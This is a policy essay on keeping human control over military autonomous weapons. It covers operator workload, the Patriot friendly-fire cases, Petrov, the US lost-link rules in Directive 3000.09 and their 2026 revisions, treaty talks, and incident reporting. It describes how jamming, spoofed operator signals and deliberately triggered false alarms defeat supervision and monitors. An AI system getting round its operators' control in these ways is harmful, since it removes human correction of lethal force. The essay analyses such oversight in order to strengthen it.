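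By contrast, a formula by Murphy and Burke, which Boulanin and colleagues reproduce, requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (such as a camera or gun), and one safety officer overall. A single vehicle with one payload therefore needs three people, and five such vehicles need 11.

The fan-out formula counts only the time needed to answer a machine's requests, while Murphy and Burke's formula also includes people who watch the payload and the surroundings even when the machine has not requested help. A machine that has not detected its own error won't request help, so an army that uses the fan-out to decide its staffing is relying on the vehicle's monitor to catch every serious problem.

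Ten vehicles are too many even for answering requests, because requests arrive at random times and the operator can handle only one at a time. If ρ is the share of time the operator is busy and s is the average handling time, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of s·ρ/(1 − ρ). This assumes handling times also vary at random around the average. The last column shows how many requests wait longer than the two minutes to spare in the example with video.

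| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13 seconds | 4% |
| 3 | 30% | 51 seconds | 15% |
| 5 | 50% | 2 minutes | 30% |
| 8 | 80% | 8 minutes | 65% |
| 9 | 90% | 18 minutes | 81% |

An operator handling five vehicles is idle half the time, yet almost a third of the answers come too late. With ten vehicles, the queue of requests would grow without limit.

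The formula assumes that vehicles keep sending new requests while they wait. If each vehicle stops until it gets an answer, the average wait falls to about one minute for five vehicles and three minutes for nine, but the vehicles spend more time standing still. An aircraft that has to keep flying may keep encountering new situations while it waits.

If a second operator shares the requests from nine vehicles, the average wait falls from 18 minutes to about 30 seconds, though each operator is then busy only 45 per cent of the time.

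Jamming makes requests arrive together. If a jammer cuts off five vehicles and all of them request help when the link returns, the last one waits eight minutes and the average wait is four minutes, twice the average when requests arrive at random. An enemy can also set off the monitors on purpose and attack while the operator is busy with false alarms. The operator could answer the most urgent request first, but software that has just flagged the scenes as unfamiliar would have to rank the requests.

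### The Patriot crew that had one minute

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen, although people were supervising the system. Later in the invasion, Patriot missiles destroyed a second aircraft, the US Navy F/A-18 described earlier.

The Tornado was descending to its base after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen appeared to be coming straight at them. The system sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired.

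The crew could have intervened by holding fire, but they lacked time and information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The British board of inquiry thought a wider view of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

The board also criticised the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

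*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) emphasises that the battery depended on a single source of identification, which failed. The Tornado's transponder, which answers identification signals, had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal, but they might not have helped, because the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any signal during its mission.

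After the earlier shootdown, Hawley writes, commanders added another human check by keeping the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. The launchers were on standby in the F/A-18 case, and the officer at battalion headquarters who ordered them to ready meant only to prepare. According to Hawley, the F/A-18 was hit because the missile's own seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to the aircraft.

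The second check failed because the machine acted on the officer's order in a way he did not intend. The same could happen with the reconnaissance vehicle if an operator pressed "continue" to keep it watching and the software treated this as approval of its label. Each button should therefore show what the vehicle will do next.

The investigations reached different conclusions about responsibility. For the Tornado, American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence and that nobody had been disciplined. For the F/A-18, a Washington Post article reprinted by the AI Incident Database reported that a military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two batteries. Hawley adds that an army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an example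 of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

### Was the crews' trust unreasonable?

The system's record partly explains why the crews trusted it. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, and none of the missiles caused any damage. The system shot down two coalition aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But adding those two engagements to the nine against missiles makes 11, of which two, or 18 per cent, were wrong.

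A crew that refused to fire whenever it was unsure might therefore have let real missiles through. The crews needed a way to tell the two wrong cases from the nine right ones, and telling them to be more sceptical would not have given them one.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with better displays and training. Hawley agrees that the fully automatic mode was wrong for such crowded airspace, but he is less confident in operators. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He also thinks automation is appropriate when many missiles arrive at once, because people who tried to check each one would be overwhelmed.

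More supervision also made it harder to defend against missiles. After the second shootdown, the air force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the rule effectively put the batteries out of action. They fired no more missiles in that campaign, but the Iraqis fired no more at them either, so nobody learned how much harm the rule would have done.

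Hawley reported in 2017 that the army had added such incidents to its training and now taught crews to question the system's classifications. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both crew members ejected safely. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes that shootdown and a near miss with another aircraft to many causes, some systemic.

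### What Stanislav Petrov knew

Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a missile warning in 1983, is the usual example of a human who corrected a machine. He had good reasons. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017) recounts that his training had led him to expect a massive American attack, so five missiles seemed too few, and that he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual.

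Radar could detect missiles only some time after launch, which limited the value of the radar evidence. Petrov was also unsure of his judgment. In a Los Angeles Times interview, *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. He then told his commander that the system was wrong.

Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov knew how a real attack would look and had a second sensor that did not share the satellites' weakness. Nobody was jamming his equipment, and the supposed missiles had to cross from one continent to another, which gave him more time. The reconnaissance vehicle operator's position is more like the Patriot crew's.

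Such a correction doesn't always depend on one officer's intuition. In 1979 computer errors caused false warnings at several American headquarters that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Radar and satellite reports exposed the error, according to an account collected by the National Security Archive, but only after the United States had begun preparing its nuclear bombers.

These cases cannot show how often human supervision works. People remember Petrov because he was right and the alarm was about nuclear war, and they remember the Patriot crews because aircraft were lost. There is no comparable list of the times an operator quietly corrected a machine, or stopped one that had been right. The cases are better evidence of what an operator needs to make a good decision, and they support providing independent information, such as a thermal image from a second vehicle.

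A second person can also help, if that person is free to disagree. According to the same National Security Archive account, three officers on a Soviet submarine in 1962 had to agree before it could launch a nuclear torpedo, and one refused. Boulanin and colleagues recommend spreading a decision among several people. But each extra person adds time on a jammed link, and two people who read the same misleading message are likely to make the same mistake.

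### Settling authority in advance

The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp, uses the Petrov case to argue that states should prepare for people to retake control of autonomous weapons. Jensen and Sharp expect armies to field weapons that normally work without human decisions. They want states to build in an override for commanders, encourage commanders to use it when circumstances require, and decide beforehand who is accountable if an override goes wrong. They would not punish anyone for an override that was justified at the time, even if the result was bad.

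The 2016 Predator crash, in which the pilot and the instructor each thought the other was in charge, is a good argument for settling authority beforehand. A vehicle's orders could specify who may override it, who will deputize if that person can't be reached, and which decisions each may make based only on a text message.

The penalties are harder to get right. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the machine is wrong. If the army punishes mistaken overrides but not mistaken deference, a cautious operator will not step in, even though stepping in is more likely to be right. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* indicates that Petrov's decision did not help his career, so his experience would not encourage operators to step in either.

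Jensen and Sharp's exception for justified overrides reduces this problem, but someone has to judge afterwards which overrides were justified. The reprimand that Hawley criticised shows how easily a board that knows the outcome can overestimate what an officer should have seen. A fairer system would judge deference and intervention by the same standard. It would also record exactly what was on the operator's screen, so that a board could judge the decision on that information and not blame an operator who saw only "armoured vehicle, 12 infantry, 97%" for missing the tractor.

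The proposal doesn't address jamming, which could cut the command link that an override needs. An enemy who could imitate the operator's signal could also use the override to stop the vehicle or send it somewhere else. The vehicle must check that each order is genuine, which adds data to a link that may have little room for it. It must also have instructions for what to do if it asks for a decision and gets no answer.

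## When may an armed machine carry on without its operator?

If an armed vehicle requests a decision from its operator and receives no reply, its stored instructions must also determine whether it may fire. The United States has had a written policy on this since 2012, revised it in 2023, and began another revision in 2026. The policy does not apply to unarmed vehicles.

### The 2012 rule on lost communications

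The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, distinguishes weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. These can be single targets or a specific group, such as a particular tank formation. The reconnaissance vehicle is semi-autonomous because its operator approves every shot.

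The 2012 directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and engaging a target when communications were degraded or lost, unless an authorised operator had already selected that target. A vehicle could therefore finish an attack on a rocket launcher that its operator had selected a minute earlier, but could not attack a second launcher that it found by itself.

Testers can check such a rule directly by cutting the link, showing the weapon new targets and seeing whether it fires. But the rule set no time after which a selection expires, although a truck that carried ammunition at noon may be carrying wounded people at one o'clock. It also did not define "degraded", so it was unclear whether the rule applied to a link that could pass text but not video.

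Three senior officials could approve a weapon that departed from the rule, once before formal development and again before fielding. Fully autonomous weapons needed the same two approvals, except for some used for local defence or for non-lethal attacks on equipment.

### What the 2023 version changed

The lost-link rule is missing from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text. It mentions jamming and degraded communications only in its glossary, which lists them with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as possible causes of failure. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such failures to acceptable levels. According to the glossary, reducing them this way does not mean never engaging targets.

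The definitions preserve part of the old rule. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. A vehicle designed to start choosing targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it needs senior approval. The result for these deliberate designs is much the same as in 2012.

The two versions differ more on accidents. Suppose a vehicle is designed to hold its fire after losing its link to the operator, but a software fault makes it shoot at a new target. This would have breached a specific design requirement in the 2012 version. Under the 2023 version, only the general duty to minimise failures applies, which gives testers less to check against.

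The 2012 version also required a weapon to terminate an engagement or seek the operator's input if it could not complete the engagement in the time its commander and operator intended. The 2023 version keeps this rule and adds limits on the geographic area and other relevant constraints. If the link is jammed, the weapon can't obtain input, so it must terminate the engagement.

This rule applies when the weapon cannot keep to a limit, so an approved autonomous weapon that loses contact inside its permitted area and time may carry on. The rule covers only constraints that somebody has set. At the junction, the vehicle is within its permitted area and time, and nobody wrote a constraint about tractors towing burnt-out carriers. The directive does not specify whether a weapon that ends an engagement should stay where it is or leave.

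Under the 2023 version of the directive, weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles need no senior review if they attack only equipment and an operator supervises them. Suppose the reconnaissance vehicle had a second gun that automatically shot down attacking drones. The operator must be able to stop this gun before it does unacceptable damage, but a jammer would remove that ability, probably just as the drones arrived. The directive does not state whether the gun should then stop or keep operating. Stopping would leave the vehicle defenceless, but if the gun kept operating, nobody could prevent it from shooting down a friendly drone.

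The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 this waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires the military services to have lawyers review their weapons.

The 2012 version had a clear default for when a machine loses its link to its operator, but the 2023 version leaves each programme to work one out. When the 2023 version was released, Breaking Defense quoted a description of it as "not a major policy change", and another Breaking Defense article reported that experts saw it as a clarification without major new limits. Those descriptions are fair for what officials may approve, but they leave out the change on lost links.

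### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how American forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified but unpublished. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon expects in a new chapter on the future to move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon also says there that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

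A human who monitors the machine is "on the loop", and jamming the connection removes that person's control entirely. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future, so the statement does not contradict the doctrine. Without the full text, outsiders can't check whether the doctrine covers lost communications.

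On 5 June 2026 the president ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and required it to be reviewed every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive had never before had a fixed schedule for revision. By early December the department did not appear to have published a revised text, so the 2023 version was still the latest public one.

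Two of the memorandum's requirements for AI systems conflict when a weapon is jammed. The systems must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. They must also be robust, which includes performing outside their intended operating conditions. A jammed weapon that keeps attacking might count as robust, but it would not be controllable.

A further passage requires that no company or adversary be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American troops depend on. It refers to contracts, so it is probably aimed mainly at suppliers who might switch off their software. Read literally, it is also a reason not to field any weapon that an enemy can disable with a jammer. Whoever writes the new directive will have to decide which aim takes priority.

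The definitions are also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the current ones. CSIS wants to treat the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. Any rule on lost links would then have to specify which link matters. For example, if a drone finds a tank, software at a headquarters assigns the tank to a missile battery, and the battery fires, at least two links could be lost.

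Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, to bring the forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Such a command requires a law from Congress. If Congress does not pass one, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

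The new command could change who checks how a weapon behaves after it loses its link to the operator. Under the 2023 directive, the services and the special operations command design and test weapons, and the regional and other combatant commands use them. The new command is supposed to have powers like those of a service, so it might design, test and use weapons itself. It could then correct a faulty lost-link procedure faster, but it would also have more reason to accept a weapon it urgently wanted. Much would depend on whether the Pentagon's separate testing office kept its power to object.

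### The case for holding fire

One position is that a weapon should stop using force whenever it loses contact, mainly because losing contact can bring several dangers at once. Nobody can correct the weapon's mistakes, and an enemy with a jammer is probably nearby, so the weapon is more likely to face a situation it was not tested for. A jammer can also cut off many vehicles with the same software at once, and they may all make the same mistake.

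A rule based on the link is also much easier to build than one based on the scene, because the vehicle needs only its lost-link timer, not a monitor that can recognise an unfamiliar scene.

Taken literally, the rule would forbid many ordinary weapons. A homing missile may have no contact with anyone after launch, and it can't stop in mid-air. Supporters therefore need to apply the rule only to new attacks, as the 2012 directive did. A missile already heading for a target that a person chose could continue, but a drone still looking for a target could not attack.

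### Does this give the enemy a sanctuary?

The main wartime objection to making a weapon stop when jammed is that the enemy can then protect an area with a radio transmitter. In the earlier example, the operator and an equally powerful jammer were 11 kilometres apart, and the vehicle's radio could work through noise ten times as strong as its orders. The vehicle is then cut off wherever it is more than √10, or about 3.2, times as far from the operator as from the jammer. Over open ground, these places form a circle with a radius of about 3.9 kilometres and an area of about 47 square kilometres.

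An enemy could park rocket launchers anywhere in that circle and be safe from every weapon bound by the rule. The launchers might kill people the jammed weapons could have protected. Anyone who supports holding fire must weigh those deaths against the ones the rule prevents.

A vehicle that loses permission to attack can keep its other permissions. It can still navigate, observe the launchers, record their positions and relay messages for vehicles whose links work. The enemy has stopped one vehicle from firing but has not hidden the launchers, and once the vehicle regains contact, its operator can select them as targets for artillery. In the earlier example, the vehicle had to retreat 1.6 kilometres to regain contact, which takes about five and a half minutes at 5 metres per second.

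The jammer's transmissions also reveal its position. Two vehicles can locate it by each measuring the direction of the noise and finding where the two lines cross. An army can also bring its own transmitter closer. A relay drone four kilometres from the jammer reduces the circle's radius to 1.4 kilometres and its area to about 6 square kilometres.

This reply is convincing for reconnaissance vehicles, but weaker for a small attack drone that has 20 minutes of battery and can only attack. If its operator marks a tank before the jamming begins, the drone can still home in on it, which is semi-autonomous under the 2023 directive. If the operator has not marked a target, the drone is wasted. The reply also depends on the army having artillery in range and on the launchers staying in place for several minutes, though a competent crew would move them sooner.

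The case for holding fire when the link to the operator is lost is weakest for weapons that defend people. If a ship's automatic gun stopped firing at incoming missiles because its link was jammed, the crew would be left undefended. Both versions of the directive treat the defence of crewed ships and bases separately, and a rule about holding fire needs the same exception.

### Bounds that a commander sets beforehand

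Another position is that contact with the operator matters less than whether a person has made the decision to attack. Armies already expect soldiers to act when their radio fails. The commander gives them a short statement of the operation's purpose and limits, called the commander's intent, and they use it when the plan no longer fits. A commander could similarly permit a machine to attack specified targets in a set area for a set time. The commander would make this judgement before any jamming, with more time and information than an operator who has a minute to decide.

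This position is strongest where the commander knows the area well. Suppose an uncrewed boat is looking for enemy warships in waters closed to other shipping. Warships are large and few other things look like them, and the commander can check before departure that no civilian vessels are there. A boat that had to turn back whenever it was jammed would be useless against the ships most likely to carry jammers. The 2023 directive fits this approach, since its limits on time and area must match what the commander and operator intend.

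The bounds are useful only if the machine can check them without help.

| Bound | What the machine needs | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock | None, if the clock is on board |
| Number of shots | A counter | None |
| Area | Its own position and the target's | The error grows with distance travelled |
| Type of target | Image software | None directly, but strange scenes become more likely |

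Designers can compensate for the position error by shrinking the area in which the machine may attack. If the commander permits attacks in a square one kilometre wide and the machine's position estimate may be off by up to 100 metres, the machine should treat a 100-metre strip along each edge as forbidden. The remaining square is 800 metres wide and covers 64 per cent of the original area. If the error can reach 200 metres, only 36 per cent remains.

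The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the area is empty of civilians at the start, and civilians arrive at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that some have arrived after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/120), which is 8 per cent after 10 minutes, 22 per cent after half an hour and 39 per cent after an hour. A commander who will accept no more than 5 per cent has to let the permission expire after about six minutes. In a closed stretch of sea where a stray boat appears on average once a month, the permission could last about a day and a half at the same 5 per cent risk.

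The comparison with soldiers is limited because a soldier who knows the commander's intent can see that an order no longer makes sense, whereas a machine can only check the conditions it was given. Suppose the commander had permitted the reconnaissance vehicle to fire at armoured vehicles within 500 metres of the junction between ten and eleven o'clock. The vehicle arrives at half past ten, and its software labels the tractor and the carrier as an armoured vehicle with infantry. A soldier with the same instructions would notice the tractor, but the vehicle finds every condition met and fires at the farm workers.

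Advance permission is therefore reasonable where a wrong label would hurt nobody, as in the closed stretch of sea, but dangerous on a road near a village. The place matters more than the quality of the machine. A commander who can't keep civilians out, or at least learn quickly that they have arrived, has little basis for giving advance permission.

### The case for a treaty

The history of Directive 3000.09 gives supporters of a treaty a good argument. The American rule on lost links lasted about ten years, until a deputy secretary signed a new version of the directive without it. The directive may change again as often as every year. A government can't alter a treaty so easily, and other governments can object if it breaks the terms.

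A treaty would also address the fear that restraint helps the enemy. The new American doctrine cites adversaries' progress as one reason why forces may need completely autonomous systems, and those adversaries can cite American progress to justify their own. If both sides agreed that their weapons would hold fire after losing contact, neither would give the other a one-sided advantage. Both could use jammers to create sanctuaries from these weapons.

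UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a binding agreement. States discussed these weapons in Geneva in November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them.

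The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The participants settled on "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

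The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. It noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be directly relevant to unanticipated situations. But the treaty would need to define "unpredictable", because nobody can predict how image software will label every scene, and a very strict definition would forbid nearly every weapon that uses such software.

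The harder objection is that compliance with the treaty would be difficult to verify. A vehicle could hold its fire during an inspection and receive software the next day that lets it choose its own targets. After an attack, only the vehicle's records might show whether a person had selected the target, and the army that sent it would control those records. A state that kept the treaty could therefore face an enemy that was secretly breaking it.

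Supporters can answer that armies accept other rules that nobody can verify in advance, such as the duty to spare soldiers who surrender. Those rules still influence training and allow courts to punish people who break them. This is a fair reply, but courts need evidence, so a useful treaty would probably have to require records of who or what selected each target. For the next two years at least, how a weapon behaves after losing its link will depend mostly on national policy.

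### Permissions that shrink at once and return slowly

An army could combine some of these positions by adjusting what a weapon may do as conditions change. Oktenli proposed in 2026 that a system's permissions should shrink as soon as there is evidence of trouble, and return only after lasting evidence that the trouble is over. This is an argument about design, and nobody appears to have published trials of it.

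The software's permission state is the set of actions it may carry out at a given moment without new human input. The table shows how this might work for the reconnaissance vehicle. The thresholds are invented and are not Oktenli's.

| Event | Effect on permissions |
|---|---|
| The link works and the operator is watching | The vehicle may drive, observe, report and carry out shots that the operator approves |
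| The operator's messages stop for ten seconds | The software locks the gun and cancels any approval not yet used |
| The vehicle reaches the junction, and the software gives its confident wrong label | No change: the vehicle may record the scene, but the gun stays locked |
| The position error may have reached 50 metres | The vehicle may no longer enter the village, only stop or retrace its route |
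| The link returns for five seconds | No change |
| The link has been steady for a minute | The vehicle may send its pictures and ask for orders |
| The operator sees the current scene and gives a new order | The vehicle may drive on, and may fire only at targets approved from now on |

The gun is locked before the vehicle reaches the junction, so the people there are safe from it even though the monitor never detects anything unusual. The scheme's main attraction is that the most dangerous permission depends on a timer, which engineers can test thoroughly, rather than on software that has to recognise an unfamiliar scene.

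The scheme has limited benefit for the reconnaissance vehicle, which already needed approval to fire. It prevents the vehicle from using an old approval on a new scene and keeps it out of the village when its position is uncertain. The benefit would be far greater for a vehicle with advance permission to fire, because losing the link would suspend that permission too.

But a commander who gave advance permission did so because the link might fail, so someone must still choose which evidence should lock the gun. If a lost link is enough, the scheme amounts to holding fire whenever contact is lost. If designers exempt lost links and rely on the other alarms, the scheme allows attacks within the commander's bounds and again depends on the monitor. Oktenli's idea can carry out either policy but does not settle which is right.

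The software is slow to unlock the gun because unlocking it by mistake may kill someone, while locking it by mistake usually just loses the army some time. Suppose the vehicle checks every ten seconds whether conditions are normal, and a check wrongly passes 20 per cent of the time when they are not. If one pass were enough to unlock the gun, it would often unlock too early. The chance that six checks in a row all wrongly pass is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000, if the errors are independent.

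Waiting for six good checks in a row delays the return to normal operation. If conditions are normal and each check correctly gives a good result 95 per cent of the time, six in a row take about 72 seconds on average, compared with about 11 seconds for one. The two Reaper crashes on runways suggest that a delay that would help in one emergency can do harm in another, so a slow return suits the permission to fire better than it suits steering or braking.

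If the vehicle unlocks its gun only after a full minute of unbroken contact with its operator, an enemy could keep the gun locked indefinitely by jamming the link for one second in every fifty. Such short bursts use little power and make the jammer harder to locate. The software could instead require good contact for 54 of the last 60 seconds, so that these bursts would not keep the gun locked.

An enemy who can imitate the operator's signal poses the opposite problem. The enemy could fake every check in the same way, so passing six might be no better evidence than passing one. The vehicle should therefore unlock the gun only after it receives a new order with a valid cryptographic signature, which an enemy can't forge without the operator's key.

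## How does an incident become a change in the next machine?

Suppose the reconnaissance vehicle gets back from the junction without firing. Its memory holds pictures of a tractor towing a burnt-out carrier, and a report of an armoured vehicle and infantry. The report was wrong, but the mistake hurt nobody, so it was a near miss. People have to complete eight steps before the next vehicle can do better, and they can lose the case at any of them. The table follows 1,000 such events through these steps, assuming for illustration that each step keeps 80 per cent of the cases that reach it.

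| Step | How it can fail | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the error | The label looks plausible, and nobody opens the pictures | 800 |
| Someone reports it | The operator is busy or fears blame | 640 |
| Someone records it with usable data | The record leaves out the pictures or the software version | 512 |
| A team investigates | The supplier won't let the team examine the software | 410 |
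| The team makes a recommendation | The recommendation is too vague to act on | 328 |
| Someone pays for the change | The contract doesn't cover it | 262 |
| Engineers or trainers make the change | Some vehicles keep the old software | 210 |
| Someone checks that it works | Nobody repeats the scene | 168 |

The army would underestimate these losses because its safety office sees only the 512 recorded events. Of those, 168 get through the five later steps, or 33 per cent (0.8⁵ is about 0.33). Only 17 per cent of all events get through, but nobody can calculate that figure without knowing how many errors went unnoticed.

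A common fault has several chances to be fixed. If one fault causes ten events, and each has an independent 17 per cent chance of leading to a working fix, the chance that at least one does is 84 per cent. A rare combination like the one at the junction may occur only once before it does serious harm. Repetition doesn't help if the process fails at the same step every time, for example because the monitor never flags that kind of error.

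### Where cases get lost

An operator who reports the mislabelled tractor has to do paperwork about something that hurt nobody, and may look careless. The unit may also want to protect a vehicle it likes. In an October 2026 letter reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Owen West and Max Strasiser said the Pentagon plans to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which autonomous systems to expand and which to cut. This is a sensible way to spend money, but it gives units and suppliers a reason to keep quiet about near misses. A rival supplier has a reason to expose them, but rarely has access to the pictures.

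Even people who know about a weakness may not write it down. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example from FEMA, the American disaster agency. FEMA used image software to assess damage to buildings. Officials found that it was unreliable at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record, and FEMA continued with that supplier for another 12 months. Colleagues elsewhere in the country could have relied on the software without knowing about the problem. FEMA has since retired the software.

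Investigators also need access to the software. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on a later GAO review, the Air Force complained in a response about a lack of transparency in the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. A team without the training images could confirm that the software mislabels the tractor, but not whether those images included a tractor towing a carrier.

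A recommendation has to name something that people can build or teach. "Operators should take more care" would not help an engineer. A software change might take months, but an order to open the pictures before passing on any report of infantry could take effect within a day, and the army can use it until the new software works.

The contract may not require the supplier to make the change. Officials on Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds possible targets in images, told GAO that early contracts lacked clear requirements, so they could not hold suppliers to account. The officials are adding performance requirements to later contracts. Price can be another obstacle. The army rejected proposals to license targeting software for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

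### Who reports, and who may read the report

American armed forces call accidents mishaps and sort them into five classes, from A, the most serious, to E. The rules, summarised by Semper Admin Portal, a reference site on Marine Corps administration, also set out how safety boards work and coordinate with administrative and criminal investigations. The underlying instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 6055.07* (2011), has separate enclosures on privileged safety information and on friendly fire.

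"Privileged" means the armed forces may use the information to prevent accidents but not to punish anyone. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, so a pilot can admit to misreading a screen without creating evidence for a disciplinary hearing. The privilege also covers the board's deliberations.

The US Air Force's public accident boards, whose reports supplied most of the crash accounts above, are legal investigations, which are separate from safety investigations and serve other purposes. An administrative investigation may find someone culpable and recommend punishment, according to *AFPAM91-206* (2019), an Air Force pamphlet on accident investigations. Witnesses therefore have more reason to be guarded, although the public learns more from these boards than from the safety boards.

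Outsiders who obtain a safety record may get only part of it. One U.S. Air Force record covers an incident in which controllers lost an aircraft's transponder signal. The released version gives the times and altitudes, but a note shows that the safety centre's lawyers ordered some text removed.

Four other systems collect reports or lessons:

- The Joint Lessons Learned Information System is the American military's shared database of observations from exercises and operations. Staff review the entries and can pass a problem to the office responsible for solving it.
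- NASA's Lessons Learned Information System holds short accounts of what went wrong or right on projects, each with a recommendation.
- The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA runs it for the FAA and removes names before publishing. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but accidents and crimes are excluded.
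- The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a case, and most entries rely on press reports.

| System | Reason to report | Detail | Who can read it | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military safety investigation | Orders, with confidentiality for witnesses | High | Mainly military safety staff | Offices must answer recommendations |
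| Public accident board | Orders, but witnesses risk blame | High | Anyone, after release | Normally none, as the board only states causes |
| Joint Lessons Learned | Orders and professional habit | Varies | Approved users, with a classified version | Only for problems assigned to an office |
| NASA lessons | Professional habit | A short summary | Largely public | None for most readers |
| Aviation Safety Reporting | Protection from some penalties | The reporter's own account | Anyone | None, though NASA can send alerts |
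| AI Incident Database | Public interest | Whatever the press found out | Anyone | None |

The near miss at the junction doesn't fit well into any of these systems. It caused no damage or injury, so a full safety investigation is unlikely. The aviation system does not cover ground vehicles, and the press will probably never hear of the near miss. That leaves the military's lessons system, where an entry might describe the mistake in a paragraph but leave out the images an engineer would need. The army may also classify the images because they show how well its cameras work, which would keep them from allies and other suppliers with similar software.

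An army could protect people by keeping the operator's explanation confidential, and still share the pictures, the software's scores and its version number with engineers on other programmes. If the pictures are secret, engineers could build an artificial scene with the same combination of objects and share that instead.

### Logs in place of witnesses

No crew member saw the tractor, so investigators depend on the vehicle's log. A useful log includes the camera images, the raw score for every label, the estimated position, the state of both links, the software version and every order received. The log also needs a reliable clock so investigators can match it with a recording of the operator's screen.

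Jamming delays this evidence. The heavily jammed link described earlier carries 10 bits per second. One megabyte of pictures would take more than nine days to send at that rate, so the vehicle has to store the log and bring it back.

To save space, designers may keep detailed images only from the seconds around an alarm. At the junction, the software reported high confidence and the monitor raised no alarm, so that rule would delete the images investigators need. The vehicle should also save images at regular intervals. One 5,000-byte picture every ten seconds takes up only 1.8 megabytes an hour.

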